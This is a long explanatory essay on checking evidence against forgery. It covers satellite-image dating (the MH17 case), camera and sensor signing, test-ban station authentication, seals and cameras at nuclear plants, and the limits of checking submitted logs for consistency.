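A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth roughly every 95 minutes on a predictable path. Public catalogues describe each path in a two-line element, two rows of numbers that software uses to compute where the satellite was at a given minute. Luke Fischer of SkyFi, a marketplace for satellite images, told SpaceNews that customers can check a claimed satellite and time against these numbers. The check is free, takes minutes, and would show that an image's label is false if the satellite was over Brazil when it supposedly photographed Iran.

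Checking an image against the satellite's position requires an exact time. The Russian defence ministry printed a time on each MH17 image but no time zone, and Moscow was an hour ahead of Kyiv. A satellite covers more than half its orbit in an hour, so a verifier would have had to test two positions thousands of kilometres apart.

Shadows provide a second way to check when an image was taken. If a 30-metre chimney on flat ground casts a 30-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, which happens at most twice a day at any one place. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a secret image of a failed Iranian missile launch. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, describe how outside analysts compared its shadows and viewing angle with a public database of satellites and concluded that an American spy satellite, USA 224, had probably taken it.

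Passing this check proves little, because a forger can look up the same orbit and choose a time when the satellite was overhead. But the satellite may not have been recording then, since, according to the Dutch prosecutors, a satellite records images only 10 to 30 percent of the time to save energy. The operator's catalogue shows whether it recorded the site on that pass.

### Comparing dated archives

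Landscapes change in ways that are hard to reverse. Farmers plough fields, vehicles wear tracks into grass, and builders add roofs. A verifier with a series of dated images can often work out the true date of an undated or misdated one.

Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) used evidence from outside the picture to check three of the six Russian images, all of which showed a Ukrainian air-defence base north of Donetsk. The Russian ministry dated two of them to 14 July and one to 17 July. A Buk launcher was in the yard in one of the earlier images but not in the later one, suggesting that it had left to fire at a target.

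One of the pictures dated 14 July also shows vegetation beside the base, on a patch that is bare in Google Earth's images of 2 July and 21 July. If the ministry's date were right, the plants would have grown back in twelve days and disappeared again in seven. A gap in the same vegetation is visible in an image of 19 June but not in one of 30 May, so the Russian picture probably dates from between 30 May and 2 July. Bellingcat settled on early June, partly because worn patches in the grass nearly matched those of 30 May. Even if that estimate is wrong, the two Google Earth images from July are enough to refute the ministry's date.

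The argument depends on the archive's dates. Google Earth joins strips of imagery from different days, so a user can easily read the wrong date. Bellingcat's *Who to Trust, Google or the Russian MoD?* (2015) explains how to confirm a date. The user enters the site's coordinates in the satellite operator's online catalogue, sorts the results by date and compares the free preview with the Google Earth image. In 2015 anyone could do this without paying.

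Bellingcat had also examined the pixels for signs of editing. DW's *Fake MH17 satellite pics* quotes its conclusions about one image. Bellingcat concluded from compression traces that the image had been digitally modified "with a high degree of probability", but said the comparison with older images "conclusively demonstrates" that the date was false. A sceptic can check the second finding much more easily, because that only requires looking at the same field on several dates.

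The ministry might have mislabelled the pictures by accident, but it later insisted that their times and locations were absolutely accurate. Exposing the mislabelling did not establish who fired the missile; that took a far larger investigation. In July 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025), the court held Russia responsible for the downing and for obstructing the investigations.

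Archive comparison works well against replay, as in this case. It is weaker against a forger who edits a genuine image from last week, because the fields, tracks and roofs will be up to date. The archive then shows only that the suspicious building is new. The verifier also has few dated features to compare in images of sand or snow.

The archive itself may be false. Strick describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that Yandex Maps covered with copied squares of forest, and a military area in Seoul that Naver Maps hid in the same way. Other providers' images showed both sites' buildings. IBTimes UK's *Google Earth AI Images Let Users Fake Events on Real Satellite Maps* notes that Google's short-lived image editor let people add invented events to the kind of map that had exposed the MH17 pictures. The editor produced separate images and left the archive unchanged, but a verifier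 should still retrieve archive images itself and refuse screenshots from the inspected party.

### Ordering a second image

Bellingcat also used donations from its readers to buy an image of the base that the American operator DigitalGlobe had taken at 11:08 local time on 17 July. That was 24 or 36 minutes from the time on the Russian picture, depending on the time zone. The Buk that was missing from the Russian picture was in the yard in DigitalGlobe's image, in the same place as in the other available images from 30 May to 27 July.

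DigitalGlobe's successor, Vantor, made a similar check in 2026. On 29 January militants attacked the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and images spread online that seemed to show the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport that day. Wood told SpaceNews that the company compared features on the ground and found that the online picture did not show Niamey's airport. Vantor's Tomi Maxted told AFP, in a report carried by the news site SpaceWar, that AI had almost certainly generated the images.

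The wrong runways and buildings showed that the picture was fake, because an airport's layout does not change within hours. An absence of flames in GeoEye-1's image would not have been enough, since a fire could have started after the satellite passed. Vantor sells satellite images and benefits from stories like this one, but anyone with a map of Niamey can repeat the comparison.

A second satellite image to check the first against often doesn't exist. The Dutch investigators asked a reseller with access to dozens of satellites for pictures of the suspected MH17 launch site. It had none from 17 July, and clouds had spoiled those from the 18th and 19th. China told the investigators that its satellite had not been working. The United States said it had detected the launch but kept the method secret, though it let a Dutch prosecutor consult some of the classified sources. Many satellites also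 pass over a given place at about the same hour because their orbits are similar, so a second provider may miss the same part of the day as the first.

Suppose five satellites pass over a site in a day, each recording 20 percent of the time, and clouds hide the ground on half the passes. Each pass then has a 10 percent chance of producing a usable image, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The chance is higher for a well-known reactor, because customers pay operators to photograph it. But an image of an ordinary field isn't suspect just because there is no second image.

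If the activity is still going on, the verifier can order a new image, but must pay a fee and wait for it. Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free, but each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, so a building of 20 by 30 metres fills six pixels. That may be enough to show whether something is there, but not what it is.

The comparison is more useful if it includes a different type of sensor. Radar satellites work through cloud and measure the echo of microwave pulses, in which metal objects stand out, so a plywood launcher that looks real in a photograph may look wrong on radar. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), recommends combining optical and radar images with a series of images over time. The verifier has to order its own radar image, because generators can now imitate radar too. A new image of either kind shows only the current state of the site, which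 the inspected party may already have cleaned up.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

Satellites can't show whether the separator beside a gas well was running on a given day. For photographs taken on the ground, the nearest equivalent to a satellite operator's catalogue is a camera that digitally signs each picture as it takes it. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Intel and the BBC.

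When a C2PA camera takes a photo, it records a hash of the image with details such as the camera model and the time, signs the record and stores it in the image file. The verifier's software checks the signature against a certificate that links the camera's key to the manufacturer.

An edited picture can keep this history. A program that supports the standard can crop or brighten the picture, then add a second signed record that lists the changes and refers to the first. The verifier can see that the picture started in a camera, but the camera's signature does not cover the new pixels, so the verifier has to trust the editing program or ask for the original. Software that does not support the standard may break the signature or drop the record, as many websites and messaging services do when they compress a picture. A screenshot has no camera record either. An unsigned picture is therefore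 suspicious only if the verifier told the inspected party in advance to use a signing camera and send the original file.

ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for security cameras, has developed a similar method for video. ONVIF's own account, *Deepfakes and digital trust* (2025), explains that the camera signs groups of frames and embeds the signatures in the video, and that verification fails if someone alters, removes or reorders frames. It also says that users no longer need to prove the chain of custody. That is true for detecting changes made after signing, but a company with a year of valid footage can still submit only the hour in which the separator was running.

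A signature shows which camera recorded the light, but not what the light came from. If a forger displays a generated picture on a good screen and photographs it with a C2PA camera, the camera signs the photograph correctly. This is the same problem as Baldwin's signed garbage, with a screen in place of the signal generator. The camera would sign a photograph of a separator that the company has parked beside the well but never connected just as correctly. A camera that also measures distance could expose the flat screen, but not the separator, which is a real object at the right distance.

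A camera can also sign a picture it did not take. A photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to get a valid signature on a picture from another camera, and in September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and then revoked its certificates. A verifier should therefore check both that the signature is valid and that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificate.

Adoption of signing is further along for cameras on the ground than for satellites. Leica began selling a C2PA camera in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed photographs since 2025. ONVIF was still planning in 2025 to release its software as open source. datos.gob.es describes C2PA as a model the satellite sector could apply, and its examples of signed satellite data are experiments. The executives SpaceNews quoted on trust in May 2026 cited metadata, custody, reputation and second sources, but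 none mentioned signatures. Until operators sign their images, a verifier has to get the file directly from the operator to know that nobody changed it on the way.

### Choosing the place and the moment

Signatures don't prevent staging, so a verifier needs a way to make it harder, such as choosing where and when the picture is taken. Morić and Korda propose doing this for nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia had refused inspections for years before that. The proposal would keep the treaty's limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads on each side, but rely on satellites alone instead of inspectors.

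Each state would declare its missiles, launchers and warheads. The verifier would then pick a missile silo and give the inspected party a time window to open the silo door while a satellite passes overhead. The inspected party would also open the hatches of its submarines in port. To let the verifier count warheads, it would remove the nose section of a chosen missile and uncover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

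When the verifier chooses which silo to check, the inspected party has to prepare every silo instead of only one. Suppose a state declares 100 silos empty but has loaded 10 of them, and the verifier checks 18 at random, the number of inspections New START allowed in a year. The chance that at least one of the 18 is loaded is about 88 percent. If the satellite detects only half of the loaded silos it images, the chance of catching the state falls to roughly 60 percent.

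The notice also has to be short. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours. If unloading takes as long, a state could empty the chosen silo with a day's warning but not with two hours'. Mobile launchers are quicker to hide. New START gave the inspected party an hour after the announcement to lock down the base, and American inspectors observed that this was often enough time for Russia to move its launchers out.

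Between checks, radar could show whether anyone had disturbed the ground. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, meaning where in its cycle the returning wave is. If the ground moves a distance d towards the satellite, the phase shifts by

Δφ = 4πd ÷ λ

where λ is the wavelength. At a typical wavelength of 31 millimetres, a movement of one millimetre shifts the phase by about 23 degrees. Software compares two passes and measures how well the phases agree from one pixel to its neighbours. Undisturbed ground scores close to 1, while a truck's tracks lower the score along its route. Morić and Korda show military vehicle tracks that this method revealed near a Russian base at Yelnya before the invasion of Ukraine. They suggest covering the roads to warhead stores with compacted sand, which records disturbance well, or laying metal chains across them that any truck would shift.

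This method compares images with archived ones and uses the ground as a seal that passing vehicles disturb. It shows that a vehicle passed but not what it carried. Rain, snow and growing plants also disturb the signal, and at a busy base the tracks of a forbidden truck may be lost among those of permitted ones.

Morić and Korda concede several other limits. A satellite cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so counting re-entry vehicles gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads. A state could put an inflatable dummy or a cover in a silo to make it look loaded or empty. It could do forbidden work between satellite passes, since orbits are predictable, or disguise it as maintenance. Satellites would probably miss the movement of a few weapons. Morić and Korda argue that cheating on a militarily significant scale would require many such deceptions over years, and that some would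 be detected.

Commercial satellite images may also not be detailed enough. The best commercial satellites resolve about 30 centimetres, so the mouth of an American Minuteman silo appears about 25 pixels wide. In one such image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were loaded missile canisters or water seals. American spy satellites resolve 10 centimetres or better, which would make the silo's mouth at least 76 pixels wide.

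Morić and Korda cite an American finding as evidence that remote monitoring works. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended the treaty, the United States found that Russia had not gone far over its limits. This is weak evidence because there was no known large violation for the satellites to catch or miss. Nobody has tried the open-silo checks under an agreement. A trial in which the host loads some silos and hides it would be far more informative.

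### When the companies withhold their images

Morić and Korda favour commercial images partly because a state can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can do. But a few companies take most of the sharpest commercial images, and in 2026 the two leading American firms restricted their images of an entire war zone.

The war with Iran began on 28 February. Within about a week, Planet Labs, which operates more than 200 satellites, was delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, Vantor also limited who could order or buy images of parts of the region, and both companies said no government had ordered the restrictions.

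In early April, Planet tightened its restrictions, this time citing a request from the US government. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that the company would withhold images until the war ended, with exceptions made case by case. The restriction applied retroactively to images taken since 9 March. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that studies space policy, told Space.com in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that it seemed no region this large had been closed to view before.

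Planet had restored access by early July, as SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported. In the autumn it again limited images at Washington's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), including images of Gaza and southern Lebanon that help to assess harm to civilians. The American government feared that Iran would use the pictures to attack American troops. That is a serious reason, but the restrictions still deprive verifiers of evidence.

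How much a delay matters depends on the deadline. A regulator reviewing an annual report can wait two weeks, since the picture will still arrive with its date. That is too long for a treaty partner who has to find out today whether a silo is being loaded, or for a newsroom when a forgery is already spreading. The Tehran Times picture supposedly showed a wrecked American base, and Vantor says it has never given news outlets images of American or allied forces, so the images most useful for refuting the forgery were among the hardest to get.

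A verifier can reduce this dependence by signing contracts in advance with operators in several countries, such as Airbus in Europe and the radar company ICEYE in Finland. A treaty could also forbid its parties from restricting commercial images of declared sites. The ban on interference that Morić and Korda want to keep protects each state's own monitoring, but it might not stop a government from asking a domestic company to withhold images.

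The American restrictions may tighten. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House intelligence committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. It also cites Kevin O'Connell, a space-commerce official, who points out that China can easily supply pictures of the same places. A verifier could buy the Chinese pictures, but if China had a stake in the dispute, they would need the same checks as the ones Russia presented in 2014.

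## Authenticating sensor data at the instrument

Satellites are out of the inspected party's reach, but many other instruments have to be on that party's land. A flow meter has to be installed in the gas line, and a seismometer detects small underground nuclear tests best from nearby. The inspected party has access to these instruments at all times, while the verifier sees only the data it receives. Signing the data helps, as it does with cameras, but the instrument also needs protection.

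Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptography at the US Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a hard version of this problem during the Cold War. Seismometers at each country's nuclear test sites would detect explosions larger than a treaty allowed. Each side expected the other to cheat, and there was no third party that both trusted.

### What each side needs from the instrument

In his 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons calls the inspected party the host and the verifier the monitor. The host has to be able to read everything the instrument sends. Otherwise, an instrument installed to measure earthquakes could also send information about troop movements. The instrument therefore can't encrypt the data so that only the monitor can read them, but it can add a digital signature, which leaves them readable.

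The monitor needs to know that the host cannot forge a record showing no explosion, and the host needs to know that the monitor cannot forge evidence of an illegal one. A shared secret key can't protect both sides, because anyone who can check a tag made with that key can also make one. If the monitor accuses the host, an outside government must also be able to tell whether the record is genuine without trusting either side.

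Simmons proposes chaining together authentication systems supplied by different parties. For example, a box could contain three signing modules, supplied by the host, the monitor and an outside government. Each module signs every reading, and a record counts only if all three signatures are valid. Each party has to trust only its own module, and an undetectable forgery would require all three to collude. If the host publishes its own key and then claims that anybody could have forged an embarrassing record, the other two signatures still authenticate it.

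*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes physical protections for seismometers. One party builds several seismic packages, and the other takes some of them apart to look for hidden functions. Both parties then seal a package, which generates its own keys only after it is sealed, so no official ever holds the private key. If an official did hold it, a government could disown a record by saying that the official had defected and forged it. Workers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole, and fill the hole with concrete. If anyone tries to dig the tube out, the seismometers record the shaking. Inspectors also make surprise visits.

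### Messages hidden in signatures

Reading all the data doesn't fully protect the host, because a signature can itself carry a hidden message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to a 1978 American plan that would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, trucks would have shuffled 100 missiles among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would have signed one bit indicating whether the silo held a missile. Ten hidden bits can take 1,024 values, enough to identify any one silo and make it a target.

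The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a later American standard, shows where the extra bits could go. Its signature is a pair of numbers, r and s, that satisfy

r = (g^k mod p) mod q

k × s = h + x × r (mod q)

Here h is the hash of the data, x is the secret key, and "mod" means taking the remainder after division. The numbers p, q and g are public. The device picks a new random k each time, so the same data can have many valid signatures. With the small example values p = 23, q = 11, g = 2, x = 3 and h = 5, the signatures (7, 8), from k = 6, and (5, 5), from k = 4, are both valid.

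A Soviet device could therefore try one k after another until r contained the silo's number in an agreed position, which would take about 1,000 tries on average. The Americans would see only a valid signature with a random-looking r. A scheme that involves no random choice, such as RSA, prevents this because the device cannot choose among several valid signatures. The United States never used the missile plan.

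### The test-ban network

Many of Simmons's ideas are now in use. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not taken effect because too few of the required states have ratified it, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations of a planned 321. Some detect waves that explosions send through the ground, the sea or the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. The network spans 89 countries, any of which might one day be inspected.

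The 1996 Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended that all critical stations use public-key signatures, which every member state can check but not forge. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, explain that a tamper-resistant device at the station holds the private key and reports any attempt to access it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) adds that this device, a security token, generates the keys. The equipment is kept in a locked vault, cabinet or building. A switch detects when someone opens the enclosure, and the station reports the switch's status to the data centre in Vienna.

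The centre also has to know that a public key belongs to the token at the station and not to a copy in somebody's office. In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick describe how an unnamed international monitoring organisation, whose network closely resembles the test-ban system, solved this problem. A team at the station watches the equipment generate the keys, then sends the public key, signed by the team members, to a key management centre. Several operators there must approve it before the system issues a certificate linking the key to the station, so nobody can complete the process alone.

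The test-ban organisation chose the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) over RSA because RSA can also encrypt, and many governments at the time worried about exporting encryption. DSA signatures can carry hidden messages, but these could reveal less at a monitoring station than at a missile field, because the treaty lists the stations and member states can read their data.

Commands to the stations are also signed. When the centre tells a station to calibrate itself or replace its keys, the station checks the signature before acting. Without that check, someone with access to the communication line could order a calibration just as a bomb went off.

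The network has kept its basic design, but Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues report in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that the hash function and key length it adopted in 1999 no longer gave an adequate safety margin. In 2018 the CTBTO tested a stronger algorithm, ECDSA, at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. It also added support for a new token that costs 56 euros, where the old one cost more than 1,000. At that price, a regulator could reasonably require a token in every flow meter. Stations still make their own keys. The CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announced a course for April 2026 in which station staff would learn to generate keys and install certificates.

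### One frame, from reading to verdict

Suppose a seismic station in the inspected state is recording at 09:00 on 14 March. It measures ground motion in three directions 40 times a second and sends a block of data, called a frame, every ten seconds, so each frame holds 1,200 readings. These numbers are hypothetical, but the steps follow the network's CD-1.1 format as Coyne and colleagues describe it.

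1. The seismometer turns the motion into a voltage. A digitiser turns the voltage into whole numbers and adds the time.
2. The station puts the 400 readings for each direction into a separate subframe and signs them. It adds status flags. In Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 Tools for CMG-EAMs and CMG-DCMs with Platinum firmware* (2010), a manual for one maker's equipment, these can report an open vault door, a broken seal, moved equipment or a clock that is off by a thousandth of a second.
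3. The station combines the three subframes into a frame with the sequence number 48,213, computes a hash of the whole frame and signs it.
4. The centre computes the hash again from the data it received, checks the signature with the station's public key, and confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate.
5. The centre compares the time and sequence number with those of the frames it already holds, and reads the flags.
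6. If everything is in order, the readings go into the search for explosions, and analysts can compare them with those from other stations.

The table shows how these steps deal with different kinds of deception by someone who does not control the token.

| Deception | What the centre receives | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Invented readings | The signature check (step 4), because the forger cannot sign with the station's key |
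| Alteration | A real frame with one reading changed from 1,904 to 190 | The signature check (step 4), because the hash no longer matches |
| Replay | An unchanged quiet frame from last week | The time and sequence number (step 5), which belong to last week |
| Replay with a new date | Last week's frame, relabelled 14 March | The signature check (step 4), because the signature covers the date |
| Deletion | Nothing | A gap in the sequence numbers (step 5) |
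| Staging | A correctly signed frame of a false signal | Possibly the flags (step 5) or other stations (step 6) |

After an outage, a station sends its newest data first and older data when it can, so frames often arrive late and out of order. To tell a late frame from a replay, the centre has to check whether it already holds a frame with the same number. Stations must store at least seven days of data, so a brief break in the line should only delay frames.

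A cheat may prefer to make the station fail altogether. Stations must deliver at least 98 percent of their data, so a station can send nothing for about seven days a year and still comply, and hiding a nuclear test might take only minutes. Spoiling the signatures would have a similar effect, because the centre doesn't use data with failed signatures to detect events. This rule keeps forgeries out, but it also lets the host state remove its own station from the search. The centre should therefore investigate the failure as well as discard the data. In the system that Crawford and Chadwick describe, a station that signs with an unauthorised key stays suspended until someone has visited it and fixed the problem.

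Most signature failures probably have innocent causes. Miljanovic and colleagues say that handling keys and certificates often causes problems when stations are set up, and according to CTBTO, more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. A failed signature is therefore a good reason to reject the data but only weak evidence that the host state cheated.

Stations in other countries are the best safeguard against a silenced station. When the main stations detect an event, the centre requests data from all the auxiliary seismic stations within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of it. A state can tamper with the station on its own land, but the waves from its test also reach instruments it doesn't control.

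Signatures also help only if somebody checks them. Güralp Systems notes that its receiving software could not validate incoming signatures. A regulator that buys signing meters should test that its office software rejects a frame with a bad signature, for instance by changing one digit in a signed test file.

### A false signal in a genuine sensor

A signature covers data only from the moment of signing, so the signal generator that Baldwin described can take the place of a seismometer, a flow meter or a power meter on AI chips.

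One remedy is to sign the data close to the sensor, so that less cable is exposed to attack. Simmons's buried package had the sensor and the signing equipment behind the same concrete. Crawford and Chadwick report that their organisation tried to sign data as close to the source as possible, but found this impractical for some instruments deep underground or under the sea. In those cases, the cable between the sensor and the signing equipment needs its own protection, such as a conduit with an intrusion sensor.

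A calibration command can show whether the real sensor is still connected. The centre orders a test signal, and the station's response must match the instrument's known behaviour. The test-ban specifications allow seismometers an error of 5 percent in amplitude and 5 degrees in phase. For radiation detectors, the centre can request a measurement of a known radioactive source or of a blank sample. If someone is feeding the electronics a stored spectrum of clean air, the source's characteristic lines will be missing.

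The command should come without warning, at a random time and with a signal that varies. If an oil company replaces its flow meter with a signal generator for a month, a random daily test is likely to catch it on the first day. But a cheat could instead install a switch that replaces the real signal only for ten minutes around a nuclear test. One random command a day has a 10 in 1,440 chance, or 0.7 percent, of arriving in those minutes. A skilled cheat might also build a simulator that answers the command correctly. Technicians from both sides therefore still have to open the vault together from time to time and follow the cable from end to end.

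A host state could also filter the air before it enters a radiation monitor. The detector would still pass its calibration because it works perfectly. But ordinary air always carries some natural radioactivity, so an unusually clean sample would be suspicious. Sandia National Laboratories lists watching for sudden changes in background radiation as part of authentication, alongside signatures.

### Moved sensors, stolen keys and corrupt suppliers

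A sensor can send authentic readings from the wrong place. Its status flags may indicate that someone has moved it, but the maker's manual leaves the station's owner to connect a tamper switch to each flag. Earthquake arrival times provide an independent check. Seismic waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres a second in the rock beneath the crust, so moving a station 40 kilometres could shift an arrival by up to five seconds. Coyne and colleagues put the timing error in the analysts' review at between about 0.1 and 1 second, so analysts could notice a move of 40 kilometres, but probably not one of a few hundred metres.

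Legitimate work on a station also creates an opportunity to tamper with it. If a change significantly affects a station's performance, the CTBTO reviews the station's certification. In 2025 it completed such reviews for ten stations and for a gas detector at another. A review is a good time for a joint inspection because the equipment is already open.

If the private key never leaves the token, a thief has to steal the token or gain control of it. The centre should then revoke the certificate and work out when the theft happened. It can still trust frames it received before the theft, because it holds its own copies and knows when each arrived. It should not trust a frame that arrives after the theft but carries an earlier date, even if the signature is valid. The same records help against a host state that falsely claims a theft to disown an inconvenient frame.

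A corrupt supplier is harder to deal with, because it can build in a weakness before anyone seals the box. A token could leak its own private key by hiding bits of it in the signatures it produces. At ten bits per signature, a 256-bit key would take 26 signatures, or a little over four minutes if the station signed one frame every ten seconds. Anyone who knew how to read the hidden bits could then forge the station's data.

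This is why one side takes apart some of the devices that the other side builds. Suppose a supplier delivers ten tokens and has rigged one. The verifier and the inspected party choose one at random to install and take the other nine apart. The rigged token has a 1 in 10 chance of being installed and a 9 in 10 chance of being taken apart, which exposes the supplier if the examiners recognise the tampering. This is difficult because a few altered circuits in a modern chip are very hard to see.

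Software is easier to inspect. The organisation in Crawford and Chadwick's account used open-source code for some of its authentication software and arranged access to some contractors' private code in case it wanted to review it. One standard program is also easier to review than a different program at every station, but a single flaw in it can affect the whole network. The CTBTO's own program runs at more than 100 sites.

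### Cameras and seals in nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors cannot be at every plant all the time, so the IAEA leaves cameras and seals in place. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei report in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* that in 2021 the agency maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras, which run around the clock. Inspectors review the images to check whether anyone has had undeclared access to nuclear material or misused the plant.

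A spent fuel pond looks much the same from one night to the next, so someone could hide a removal on Wednesday by substituting Tuesday's pictures, without editing them or using a generative model. A reviewer could not see the difference. The camera therefore has to add the time and a sequence number to each picture and sign it inside a housing that shows tampering, as the seismic station does. The plant's operator could still put a photograph of the pond in front of the lens or turn off the lights. But most sites have several cameras, so the operator would have to fake the view from all of them at once, and after a blackout inspectors would at least know which hours to ask about.

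Seals can cover such gaps by showing whether someone has opened a container, though they don't keep it shut. The IAEA's traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The agency records the random scratches inside each cap before use and checks them when an inspector brings the cap back, so someone who cuts the wire cannot simply fit a new cap. Other seals use a loop of optical fibre, which stops carrying light normally if somebody cuts it. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes an American system that looped a fibre around stored warheads. The system detected changes in the fibre's length of less than a thousandth of a millimetre, enough to raise an alarm if anyone moved a warhead.

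An image generator could make a picture of a seal's metal cap with the right scratches, but not the cap itself. If an inspector accepts an emailed photograph instead of examining the seal, the photograph provides no more assurance than any other picture from the inspected party.

Cameras and seals together are stronger than either alone, but perhaps by less than simple arithmetic suggests. If a cheat has a 20 percent chance of defeating each, the chance of defeating both is 4 percent only if the two fail independently. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads to Louisiana. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five separate checks that should have stopped the flight, but the people responsible had skipped or botched every one, each relying on the others. Inspectors who skim the video because the seal is intact would make the same mistake.

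### Could a generative model invent the readings?

A seismic station produces years of recordings that a generative model could learn from. Seismologists already use such models to produce artificial earthquake records, for example to train detection software. Records good enough for that purpose may not fool an analyst who suspects forgery, but a verifier should plan as if a model can forge an hour of event-free data that looks authentic when examined in isolation.

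Official discussions of AI forgery have concentrated on images and other media. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a January 2025 workshop, lists images, videos, audio and text as forms of deepfake. In *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) warn that states could forge satellite images to hide their own activities or to incriminate others. Neither report discusses instrument readings.

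Forging readings does not require a generative model. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* describes laboratory tests at the National Observatory of Athens. The researchers intercepted data travelling from common seismographs to the networks that receive them and changed the recorded waves. They found that an attacker with a password could also alter the time or the station's name. A signature applied at the instrument would have exposed this alteration in transit. The article contrasts these networks with the CTBTO, which sends its data through encrypted links. Encryption alone would not have stopped someone from changing the data before they entered the link.

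Forged industrial readings have already done damage. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer virus, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's 4,700 uranium centrifuges around 2009. While it interfered with the machines, it played recordings of normal readings back to the monitoring system. This deceived the plant's own operators, who had every reason to want accurate readings.

A signature check rejects invented readings that lack the station's signature, however realistic they are. Generative models matter more if nobody signs the data, or if the forger can feed a signal in before the station signs it. Even then, the invented record has to agree with events elsewhere. If a state feeds its station generated readings for a quiet hour and a large earthquake strikes Indonesia during that hour, seismometers around the world will record the waves, but the state's own station will show nothing. To avoid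 this mismatch, the forger would have to add waves of the right size and shape to the false signal as the real ones arrived. Inventing an earthquake to explain away a nuclear test would be harder still, because dozens of stations in other countries would have to record it too.

The oil company's flow meter has no such neighbours. It is the only meter measuring the gas in that pipe, and a model could easily invent a plausible month of readings for it. A regulator can make a comparison possible by requiring more than one meter. The gas leaving the well has to equal the gas the company sells, burns, vents or uses on site, allowing for measurement error. If the well meter shows 1,000 units and the company accounts for 850, it has to explain the other 150. If the company supplies all the figures, a model can make them add up, so at least one meter should belong to someone else, such as the pipeline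 operator that buys the gas.

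## Checking logs and records that the inspected party wrote

Many of the records a regulator reads don't come from a measuring instrument such as a flow meter. They include the reasons a well vented gas, the date a technician calibrated the meter, and the minutes of a safety review. An employee or a program on the company's own computer writes these records, and the company keeps them.

Records that the inspected party wrote are the easiest evidence to forge because the forger has no physical source to imitate. A forged photograph has to get the light and the site right, and a forged seismic record has to include earthquakes that other stations recorded, but a forged log only has to follow a format and be internally consistent. Given one genuine month of venting records, a language model can write another with the same columns and abbreviations, including a plausible delay for bad weather.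 It can also write a short program that makes the hours, volumes and totals add up.

People invented records long before generative models existed, but making up numbers by hand is tedious and leaves traces. In the Gujarat experiment, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern we wouldn't expect in real smokestack emissions. An employee who fills in a month of inspections in one afternoon may log a visit on a public holiday, or a pressure reading from a pump that was away for repair. A regulator should still check for such mistakes, since checking takes almost no effort, but a careful forger can also check for them before submitting the log.

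### Why a consistent log proves little

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested whether statistics alone can expose a fabricated technical log. The logs were for AI training, in which a program adjusts a model in many small steps and can record a row of statistics at each one. The team examined 2,700 submitted runs, including some where the submitter had tampered with the training and others where the submitter had skipped it and handed in a fabricated log that reused genuine statistics.

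None of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried could tell these fabricated logs from honest ones. The researchers caught the fabrications by redoing parts of the computation. The statistics did expose some other tampering. If a cheat reverses the direction of a share s of the adjustments, one measure of how well the adjustments agree falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its normal value, so reversing a fifth of them cuts it to about 36 percent. The framework also checks for repeated passages, which honest training never produces, but this catches only exact or nearly exact copies.

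No language model wrote those logs, so the experiment measures how little a log's internal statistics show, rather than how well a model can forge one. The limits of those statistics matter more to a regulator. If a cheating company can produce a consistent log as reliably as an honest one, the log's consistency scores 1 on the measure used earlier, which means it provides no evidence. The log is useful only if the regulator can tie it to a date, to other people's records or to work that someone can repeat.

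### Fixing the record as it is written

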